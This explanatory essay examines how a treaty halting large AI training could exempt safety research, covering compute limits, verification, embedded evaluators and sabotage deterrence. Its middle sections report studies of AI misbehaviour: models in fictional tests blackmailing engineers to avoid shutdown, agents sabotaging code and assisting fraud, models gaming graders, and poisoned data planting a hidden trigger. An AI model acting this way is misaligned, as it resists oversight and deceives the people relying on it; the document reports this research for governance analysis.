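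The biological treaty's record is discouraging. The Soviet Union helped bring it into force and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly hidden behind a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Honest governments can cause suspicion too. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials considered the project defensive because they wanted to understand the threat, but another country could easily have taken the bomblet for a weapon.

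Purpose may leave no trace, so it is harder to observe than an explosion, which shakes the ground whatever the testers wanted from it. To establish a purpose, an inspector needs plans, budgets, messages and interviews, and the organisation under inspection supplies most of these. People can also have several purposes at once, or find a new use for a result years later.

All of this applies to AI. A team that trains a model to break into computers to learn how dangerous such models could be may run the same code as a team that wants a cyberweapon. A company may sincerely want its model to be more honest and also expect to sell more of it. Researchers can easily produce a dangerous result while pursuing a permitted purpose. A rule based only on purpose can't be broken by accident, so this would not violate it.

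The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses part of this problem with a quantity limit. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the treaty's most restricted list, even for permitted purposes. Inspectors who find two tonnes don't have to work out what the state intended. An AI treaty could similarly let declared safety projects exceed the ordinary training limit, but only up to a fixed amount of computing. Projects would qualify for the allowance based on their purpose, and inspectors would check that they stayed within it by counting the operations they used.

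The one-tonne chemical limit is reassuring because it is tiny compared with the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that treaty members declared. Governments setting a computing allowance for AI safety research would have much less information to guide them. The allowance would have to be large enough to study dangerous models but too small to build one that could do serious harm, and it is not clear that such an amount exists.

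## What safety research could be done below the line

A special allowance for large safety projects matters only for research that needs large training runs, and much safety research doesn't. The table groups safety research by what it needs and shows how a limit on training size, like the one in the MIRI draft, would affect each type.

| What the research needs | Example | Under a limit on training size |
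|---|---|---|
| No model to study | Theory, or proofs that a program cannot crash | Free |
| Small models | Planting a fault on purpose to see how it forms | Free |
| Existing frontier models, unchanged | Testing behaviour or examining a model's internal workings | Free, if people may still run the models |
| Existing models, retrained | Teaching a model to behave better | Legal up to a separate limit |
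| New models above the line | Checking that a method still works on a more capable model | Banned without an exemption |

The draft's restrictions on research methods are a separate obstacle, mainly for people who retrain models.

### Proofs and small models

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, whereas ordinary testing can only show that the program behaved well on the inputs somebody tried. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by a team from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

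According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 entry points to the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes and one simulated type of computer. Still, this kind of work could help contain a dangerous model, which might otherwise escape through a bug in the software around it. A ban on large training runs would allow this work, because it involves no training. Writing the proofs did require a strong model, since such work used to take experts years, but researchers could still use one under a halt that left existing models running.

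Proving that an AI model is safe is much harder, because it first requires an exact definition of "safe". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, covers attempts to verify the plans of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Automatic translations of ordinary instructions into formal rules usually have the right grammar but often the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance. In one of the studies, blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably make it finish its tasks safely.

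Small models let researchers create a fault deliberately and study how it forms. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did this with poisoned training data, meaning examples chosen to plant a hidden behaviour. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

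Developers who inspect each batch of training data separately could miss a fault like this. The researchers found the same pattern in a tiny image classifier they trained themselves, and in a test of more worrying behaviour. For that test, they used examples of an AI gaming the way its work was graded, each with an instruction to do so. Training Qwen3-8B on these examples alone hardly affected its answers to unrelated questions. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7 percent of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3 percent before any training. Under an ordinary instruction, it behaved much as before.

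If each number list and its request took 200 tokens, the largest German experiment needed about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of what the MIRI draft allows without restriction. But somebody had to train Qwen3-8B first, and training a model of that size can far exceed that allowance, so under a ban even small-model research would rely heavily on models that already exist.

### Existing frontier models

Researchers can learn a lot from a frontier model without changing it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways current models misbehaved as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

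Tests like these can also point to causes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, a fictional chance to sabotage cancer research and varied the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved much less often when the AI was called Claude. The researchers think that safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character, and that when the model played another AI, it relied on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes science fiction about AIs that behave badly.

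Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its parameters and internal activity, which would both remain available to study under a halt. They can sometimes find a pattern linked to a particular input or output and activate it, according to Scher and colleagues, but most of the model's internal workings remain opaque.

Kutasov and colleagues also retrained Sonnet 4. Their tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail or framing someone for a crime. Before retraining, it misbehaved in 22 percent of trials. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and more examples of this kind lowered it to about 1 percent.

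A dataset of 3 million tokens worked as well as the set of refusals, which had 85 million. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit, although the advice looked very different from the tests.

The draft's limit on retraining would not stop an experiment of this size. Anthropic does not publish the size of Sonnet 4, but if it had a trillion parameters, training on the larger dataset would take

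6 × 10¹² × (8.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about half a percent of the limit. The restrictions on methods are a greater threat to such work.

Kutasov and colleagues admit they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale to more capable models. Researchers would eventually need models above the line to test this directly.

### Do findings carry over to larger models?

Some findings from small models have held in larger ones. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set. The largest model was about 22 times the size of the smallest. But some frontier models have trillions of parameters, and a model with one trillion is about 77 times the size of the largest one tested.

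Anthropic's retraining methods seem to have carried over to its production models too. Kutasov and colleagues developed them mainly on the company's small and mid-sized models, and Anthropic has applied them to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Those models behave better than their predecessors, but Anthropic improved other parts of its training at the same time, so it is hard to say how much these methods contributed.

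Other behaviours have been strong in one model and weak in others. In another 2025 experiment that Clarke and colleagues describe, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model began to sound like someone from the nineteenth century when discussing unrelated subjects. The same training had a much weaker effect on open models, so researchers who tested only those models might have thought the data nearly harmless.

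Clarke and colleagues later produced the effect in small models by adding clean data. After training on 600 requests from Michael that were answered with obsolete names, the models gave him nineteenth-century answers at most 10 percent of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got names still in use, the rate rose to 72 percent in Qwen3-8B and 77 percent in Gemma, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. This is encouraging for small-model research, but the researchers knew what to look for because GPT-4.1 had already shown the effect.

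The Claude 4 models are a more worrying case. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of conversations, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat but was not enough for models acting as agents. In fictional tests, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4, the most capable of them, was more prone to such behaviour than Sonnet 4. An experiment on smaller chat models would probably not have revealed this problem, because the older safety methods stopped working only when the models began doing a new kind of work.

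A good theory could predict such failures in advance. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple one for their own results. If *L* is the strength of the planted behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

*L* = 1/(1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*)).

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones, while *q* measures how closely the two kinds resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name Michael. The researchers chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the formula gives

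1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives

1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76.

The real rates were 0 and 72 percent. Clean examples have this effect because they show the model that number lists don't always go with German, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

With these constants, the formula also predicts that poisoned examples alone cannot raise *L* above about 0.03. This was nearly right for Qwen3-8B, which answered in German at most 4 percent of the time after training on 20 times as many. But Gemma, which is half the size, reached 74 percent in one run with 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain this. If a theory cannot explain the difference between two small models, researchers should not rely on it to predict the behaviour of a far larger one.

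### Would a halt starve alignment research?

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that a pause would hold back alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they need to watch it fail and correct it. A pause would break this feedback loop by confining researchers to GPT-4, then the leading model, or to weaker ones. Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and so mostly produced theory and toy experiments. In her view, this work did little to help align powerful AI and may have done harm, and she expected a pause to bring a similar "winter". AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* had already listed the related objection that if safety work is most useful just before a dangerous system arrives, the best strategy may be to get as close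 as possible to building one and then stop.

Events since 2023 support part of this argument. Researchers learned from newer models that safety training based on chat fails when models act as agents, a problem that was easy to miss in older models. They might not have learned this if development had stopped at GPT-4. Belrose herself found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned.

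However, the repair did not need a more capable model than the ones that had failed. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them, and could have done the same during a halt. The comparison with the years before 2020 is also weak, because today's researchers would start a halt with many capable models to study. In her own case for optimism, Belrose argued that AI models are "white boxes" because researchers can read and change everything inside them at almost no cost. A halt would not remove that advantage.

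Belrose also worried that chips would improve during a pause, so that when it ended, developers could jump to a much more powerful model without learning from the ones in between. If chip performance for the price continued to double every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years. The MIRI draft would reduce this danger by restricting chip research but would not remove it, because nobody would have tested the safety methods on the intermediate models.

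Scher and colleagues argue that researchers would have plenty to do in the meantime. People can still easily trick frontier models into giving answers that their developers tried to prevent. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. If developers cannot solve these easier problems in existing models, a lack of larger models is probably not their main obstacle.

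Scher and colleagues also think that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in very advanced systems, when humanity could no longer recover from a failure. If so, Belrose's feedback loop stops working when people most need it. Belrose expects this danger mainly from sudden jumps in ability. With gradual progress, she argues, developers could use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones. The value of research above the line therefore depends on whether people could survive and correct the next failure, which nobody can yet establish from experiments below the line.

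In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that governments should be able to restrain AI development to give safety research time to progress. He wants the restraint to leave room for alignment research on real AI systems, because he sees that research as the restraint's main purpose. He also wants AI models to do much of the research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. A safety exemption would then have to cover far more than training. Researchers would need a great deal of computing power to run existing models, and those models would have to be capable enough to do the work.

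Some supporters of a ban would have little use for such an exemption. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would rather use the time a ban provides to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to them. Carlsmith expects most methods of enhancement to take more than a decade. He is reasonably confident that a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous AI for a few years, but less sure it could do so for longer, because secret research on algorithms would be hard to stop.

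Carlsmith also estimates when another year of delay is worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

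The right length for a halt depends on how soon research below the line stops reducing risk much. In an invented example, the risk starts at 20 percent. If each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the first year removes 2 percentage points, and the yearly gain stays above 0.75 points for ten years. If the gain instead halves every year because researchers run short of useful systems to study, it falls below 0.75 points in the third year. The experiments of 2026 offer little guidance about the tenth year, but they suggest that the first few years would be productive, since researchers are still finding basic facts about small and existing models.

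### Three conditions that AI lacks

Scientists in the American stewardship program worked with settled physics, an archive of more than a thousand full tests, and designs that hardly changed. Nobody seems to have compared these conditions in detail with those of AI safety research, so what follows is inference.

AI developers do not have fixed designs. Anthropic substantially changed its safety training between Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks that models learn from and the tools they use also keep changing. A halt could partly change this by freezing the most capable models where they are.

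The archive is a more complicated case. For existing models, AI testers are better off than the stewards, because they can run a complete model as often as they like and watch what it does, while weapons scientists under the test ban may never set off a complete warhead. But AI testers have no full tests of the systems that people fear most, and tests of weaker models may mislead, as the chat-based safety training of Claude 4 did.

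AI safety researchers also have no settled theory to make up for the missing tests. Weapons scientists can compare a warhead's margin with their uncertainty about it because they know roughly what each stage must deliver. Nobody knows what score on a blackmail test would show that a superintelligent model is safe, or how far off the estimate might be. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods cannot yet rule out catastrophic autonomous action even by Claude Opus 4.5, a model they could test as much as they wanted.

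Stewardship preserves weapons that their designers already understand, while much alignment research prepares for systems that nobody has built. The closest nuclear equivalent to that research is certifying a radically new warhead without a test explosion. The National Academy of Sciences did not think stewardship could do this with full confidence.

The two programmes also have opposite purposes. Stewardship gives the United States a reason to keep the test ban by showing that its existing weapons still work, while alignment research during a halt would have to show when the halt could safely end. If stewards are too optimistic, the country may have weapons that fail, whereas the same mistake in alignment research may lead developers to build a system that nobody can control. Permitted AI research would therefore need stronger evidence than stewardship does, although it would start with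 less.

### Looking after the models already in use

These objections hardly apply to maintaining existing models. A model that was safe enough last year may need repairs even though software doesn't corrode, because attackers find new tricks and companies connect old models to new tools. The work on Claude 4 resembles warhead maintenance. Researchers found a fault, traced it to a gap in the safety training, tried several repairs and checked the results on tests that the best repairs had not targeted.

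That last check is essential because a narrow repair can hide a wider fault. Training on situations similar to the blackmail test almost eliminated blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The poisoning experiments suggest that maintainers should also test the effects of the whole training mixture, because batches that look harmless separately may cause a fault together.

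Upkeep would also be easier to exempt than most safety research, because governments could list the models it covers and cap the additional training for each one. Garwin's custodianship, the narrower alternative to stewardship, would have forbidden changes to a warhead that nobody could test. Maintainers of an AI model can test the complete system before and after every change, so a rule could allow repairs unless they made the model much more capable. The rule would work best for models that stay on a developer's own computers, because nobody can recall or repair every copy of a model that the public has downloaded.

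## How rivals could check exempt AI research, and what happens when they disagree

Repairs to a listed model, up to a fixed amount of extra training, would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors would mainly have to measure how much training was done. Research on new models is harder to check, because a rival will want to know its purpose as well as its size, and the researchers will have secrets to protect. Nobody seems to have designed a system for checking exempt safety research, but several groups have worked out how states might check compliance with an AI treaty in general, and much of that work applies here.

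### Counting chips and computation

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police forces locate existing chips from supply records, power consumption and compulsory reports, and track new ones as factories produce them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Inside these facilities, monitors would first determine whether the chips were training a model or only running an existing one. Initially, this would probably require inspectors with continuing physical access. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this checking.

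These methods suit an exemption with a computing allowance. Suppose a safety project declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the MIRI draft's limit. A thousand H100 chips would finish it in about 34 days. If they were still training after 60 days, the monitors could ask why the run had taken 26 days longer than it should have. But they could not determine the run's purpose from the count.

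States cannot yet reliably check each other's exempt AI research. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody could verify rules about computation in data centres today, but that five years of serious effort would probably be enough. They assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and armies that use the same kinds of chips for secret work. Their scheme needs special-purpose checking hardware in each data centre and a separate "mutually verified" data centre, which can process one side's secret data without revealing it to the other. This separate centre might, for example, repeat a sample of a declared training run and report only whether the result matched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests repeating part of the training, to check that a developer trained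 its model to refuse to help anyone violate a treaty.

Without such protection, a monitor who learns how many chips a country has, how they are connected and how busy they are also learns how quickly that country could mobilise computing power in a crisis, as Daley points out. The same data may show which sites do national-security work.

### Asking the people who do the work

Researchers know what their project is for, so interviewing them could help rivals check it. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty agency could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or who now work close to them, and could keep track of their jobs and whereabouts. It could also place auditors inside selected organisations, including projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, as most exempt safety projects above the training limit would be.

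*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends holding the interviews on neutral ground, with the interviewees' safety guaranteed. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers, for instance by promising asylum, and giving them ways to report that withstand intense state surveillance. It rates both measures as highly feasible within a year. They could plausibly be set up in that time, but a researcher who reports her own government may have to leave her country for good, so there will probably be few reports.

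Interviews can expose secrets too, because an important research idea may take only a few sentences to explain. Tracking researchers also places a heavy burden on people who have done nothing wrong, which is a particular problem if governments want them to move into safety work.

Arms control offers a somewhat encouraging precedent. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans watched every truck that left the gate to make sure it wasn't carrying a banned missile. But auditors at an AI laboratory would have to understand the work inside, so they would need skills that AI companies pay a lot for. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000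 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Publishing the work

The AI Futures Project avoids the question of purpose by proposing that American companies be required to devote at least 25 percent of their computing to safety and publish the resulting work. Lifland and colleagues would give outside auditors extensive access to each company to check the size of the safety share and whether the company had published all the work from it, apart from limited exceptions.

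The audit would be mostly bookkeeping. If a company used a million chip-hours in a month, at least 250,000 would have to go to the safety share. If its published experiments accounted for only 240,000, the auditors would ask about the missing 10,000. They would never have to judge whether an experiment labeled as honesty research really was. Outsiders could easily spot a flagrant attempt to pass off capability research as safety work.

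A less flagrant company could still drift towards experiments that happen to make its models more capable. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure frontier models' abilities directly, ideally with some private tests that companies can't prepare for, and to adjust the required shares if progress is too fast. They worked out these ideas in about a week and call them tentative. They wrote them for American regulation but think a modified version is also promising for an international agreement.

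Publication would help rival states greatly because any government could read the code without sending an inspector. But readers abroad would still need evidence that the chips had run the published code, so publication could only supplement the counting of computation. A company also can't safely publish everything from a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a suspicious rival would look hardest at whatever the company withheld. Stewardship offers no precedent for requiring publication, because the nuclear powers never had to publish their warhead research to continue it.

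The AI Futures Project also has a much broader plan called Plan A, under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly and open nearly all AI research to the public. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that, roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. The models' weights would stay secure, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data. Governments could look at all the research and agree to ban whatever alarmed them, so they would not need to define exempt research in advance.

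Cotra, who works at METR, likes the plan because she has tried the alternative of sending companies questions. For a METR report on the risk of losing control of AI, each question had to have an obvious connection to that risk, and METR could not ask open-ended questions such as how a company trains its models. Lawyers and communications staff worked on the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed. With open research, outsiders could follow up on things they had not known to ask about. She thinks checking compliance would be almost trivial, and rules would not have to cover every borderline case, since rival companies' researchers could object as soon as they saw something dubious.

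She doubts that it will happen, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Openness would also help secret projects. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that about 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak under full openness. The figure falls to 47 percent if researchers and auditors work behind a security boundary and release only edited reports, and to 14 percent if nobody inside may leave or communicate with the outside world. The group still prefers openness, because it worries more about badly informed regulation than about secret projects. Openness makes less sense under a strict ban with a small exemption, because such a ban relies partly on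 keeping better algorithms away from secret projects.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that the secrets that monitors would incidentally learn can prevent an agreement. He builds on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because the access that reassures a rival may also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. This conflict is sharpest where permitted and banned work take place in the same building. A missile silo is large and immobile and has one use, but a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets.

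An exempt AI laboratory resembles the plant with the fermenter. It is also harder to check than the agreement Daley analyses, which would require large training runs to be declared. Monitors of that agreement need to establish only that a run took place and how large it was, while monitors of a safety exemption may have to find out what the run contained.

Remote sensors and automated analysis let a state check more while intruding less, as Daley accepts. But they may not solve this problem, because better analysis also lets the monitoring state learn more from the data it receives. It may be able to use a series of harmless-looking totals to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments. By combining them with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, it may also work out when the next model is due. And an intelligence service can store the data until it has better tools to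 analyze it.

A government that fears spying will offer less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which strengthens the fear of spying. So better monitoring can, in Daley's words, "narrow the space for agreement".

The history of the test ban partly supports Daley. The American offer to let rivals observe subcritical experiments had led to no talks by early 2024. But seismic monitoring is a counterexample. It improved enormously after 1963 and made a ban on underground tests easier to accept, probably because a seismometer hundreds of kilometres away reveals little about how a warhead works. Whether Daley's cycle occurs seems to depend on how much an instrument reveals beyond what it is meant to detect.

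His own remedy is monitoring channels that can report on compliance separately from everything else, and that let the inspected state verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He calls this property filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow checking tasks, but no one has shown that a whole inspection system could do the same against a hostile state. Such a system also couldn't control what a rival's spies learn by other means.

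### What rivals could study together

Rivals could avoid some of these problems by doing part of the safety research jointly. But cooperation might also advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of work against these risks.

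| Area | What cooperation offers | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Tools that both sides trust because both helped to build them | A partner may plant a hidden weakness or learn about the other's hardware |
| Shared protocols | Common rules, such as a definition of an AI incident | States may steer the rules to their own advantage |
| Shared infrastructure | Enough computing for expensive safety research | A partner may misuse the computing or tamper with the system |
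| Evaluations | Test results that other countries can use | Ways of drawing out a model's full abilities also make it more useful, and some tests involve security secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues consider the first two rows easier for rivals than the last two. A method for proving how much computing a training run used, for instance, probably does nothing to make AI more capable. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Developers could guard against hidden weaknesses in checking tools by working in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

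The United States set a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

The table leaves out most of the work that a safety exemption would protect, such as retraining models to behave better or studying how they work inside. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess those areas, but they warn that some safety techniques also improve performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. So the safest topics to share are largely ways of checking research and agreeing on rules for it. Governments could begin joint work on those before they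 had a treaty, but it would not settle what each side does in its own laboratories.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The nearest working example of such checks comes from two American companies, which have let outsiders into their laboratories without a treaty. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it shows evaluators the evidence and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

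Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These terms are better than the earlier ones under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, though it removed nothing.

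The right to redact has already had large effects, for example on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

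OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
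- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

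Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

Even under generous terms, these evaluators would not be equivalent to a rival state's inspectors, because the companies chose them and invited them in. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also notes METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors. These objections would matter even more to a foreign government,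 which had no say in choosing the evaluators.

The redactions are an even bigger obstacle. Anthropic removed evidence to keep other developers from using it, and a rival state is the kind of reader it had in mind. China would receive an American organisation's conclusion without most of the supporting evidence. A Chinese inspector could be shown the evidence, but the company would have much more reason to fear what she took home. Still, a treaty could give inspectors the right that Apollo and METR had to explain what they were not allowed to show. If inspectors could report that a laboratory had withheld something, and how much it mattered, the rival would know which conclusions to doubt.

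### When a doubtful project meets a threat of sabotage

Suspected nuclear tests have led to unresolved accusations, but no state has attacked a test site over them. Very small tests offer limited advantages, and an accuser can wait. AI deterrence, by contrast, relies on the threat of stopping dangerous projects before they succeed, by covert sabotage or by bombing data centres. A formal ban would not remove the danger of such attacks. Scher and colleagues propose enforcing a ban with sanctions and similar pressure, but also disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary.

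An invented example shows how often such a threat could fall on honest researchers. Suppose there are 1,000 exempt safety projects and 5 percent of them, or 50, hide banned work. Monitoring flags 80 percent of those, which is 40 projects. It also flags 10 percent of the 950 honest ones, which is 95. The chance that a flagged project is hiding something is then

40/(40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

This is low, even though the monitor catches four out of five cheats, because there are so many more honest projects that even a modest rate of false alarms produces most of the flags.

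Now suppose a rival must decide whether to attack. Let *F* be the cost of striking an honest project, *M* the cost of missing a real breach, and *p* the chance that the project is guilty. An attack risks an average cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, while holding back risks *pM*. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If missing a breach is twice as bad as attacking an honest project (*M* = 2*F*), the state should attack only when the probability of a breach is above 33 percent, so it would leave a flagged project alone. If *M* = 10*F*, the threshold falls to 9 percent and the state would attack all 135 flagged projects, 95 of them honest. Attacking becomes the better choice once *M* exceeds about 2.4*F*. A government that believes a rival's secret project could end in human extinction or permanent domination will set *M* far above 2.4*F*.

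A state's prior belief about cheating matters at least as much as the monitor's accuracy. If a state thought that 20 percent of exempt projects were cheating, a flag would raise its estimate of the chance that the flagged project was cheating to 67 percent, and even the calmer state would strike. If it thought that only 1 percent were cheating, a flag would raise the estimate to about 7.5 percent, and neither state would strike. Years of unresolved accusations would raise the initial estimate.

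The example is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that attacks always work and that striking a guilty project does the attacker no harm. Dropping either assumption raises the threshold. The example is too optimistic in two other ways. A project may have several rivals, and the most frightened of them can attack even if the rest are calm. *F* also depends on the weapon. Bombing a data centre could start a war, but secretly corrupting a training run does the attacker much less harm if nobody finds out who did it, so a state that would never bomb a project it was unsure about might still sabotage it.

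Quiet sabotage could be especially harmful to safety research. If researchers don't notice that an attacker has corrupted an honest experiment, they may conclude that a dangerous model is safe, or abandon a method that works. The attacker would suffer too if the model later escaped control. A sensible government would include this risk in *F*, but an intelligence service that sees the project as a disguised weapon probably wouldn't.

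### Lowering the risk of a wrong attack

States could declare exempt projects in advance. Under Daley's example agreement, an undeclared large training run is a breach whatever its purpose. Owners of declared projects can also explain unusual activity before anyone sees it, as the United States did when it told the CTBTO about its 2023 chemical explosion. Under a deterrence regime, however, rivals could use the declarations to choose targets. Governments will have little reason to declare anything unless rivals promise to inspect before they act.

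An inspection could help a great deal even if it were no more accurate than the original monitoring. Suppose a second check of all 135 flagged projects also flags 80 percent of the guilty ones and 10 percent of the honest ones.

| What the rival knows | Chance of hidden work | If *M* = 2*F* | If *M* = 10*F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project is exempt | 5% | Holds back | Holds back |
| Monitoring flagged it | 30% | Holds back | Attacks |
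| A second check cleared it | 8.6% | Holds back | Holds back, barely |
| A second check also flagged it | 77% | Attacks | Attacks |

The frightened state would now attack about ten honest projects instead of 95, though it would also spare eight guilty ones that the second check wrongly cleared. The calmer state, which attacked nobody before, would now attack the projects that failed both checks, and would usually be right. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If the same odd but innocent feature of a project triggers both, the second adds little information.

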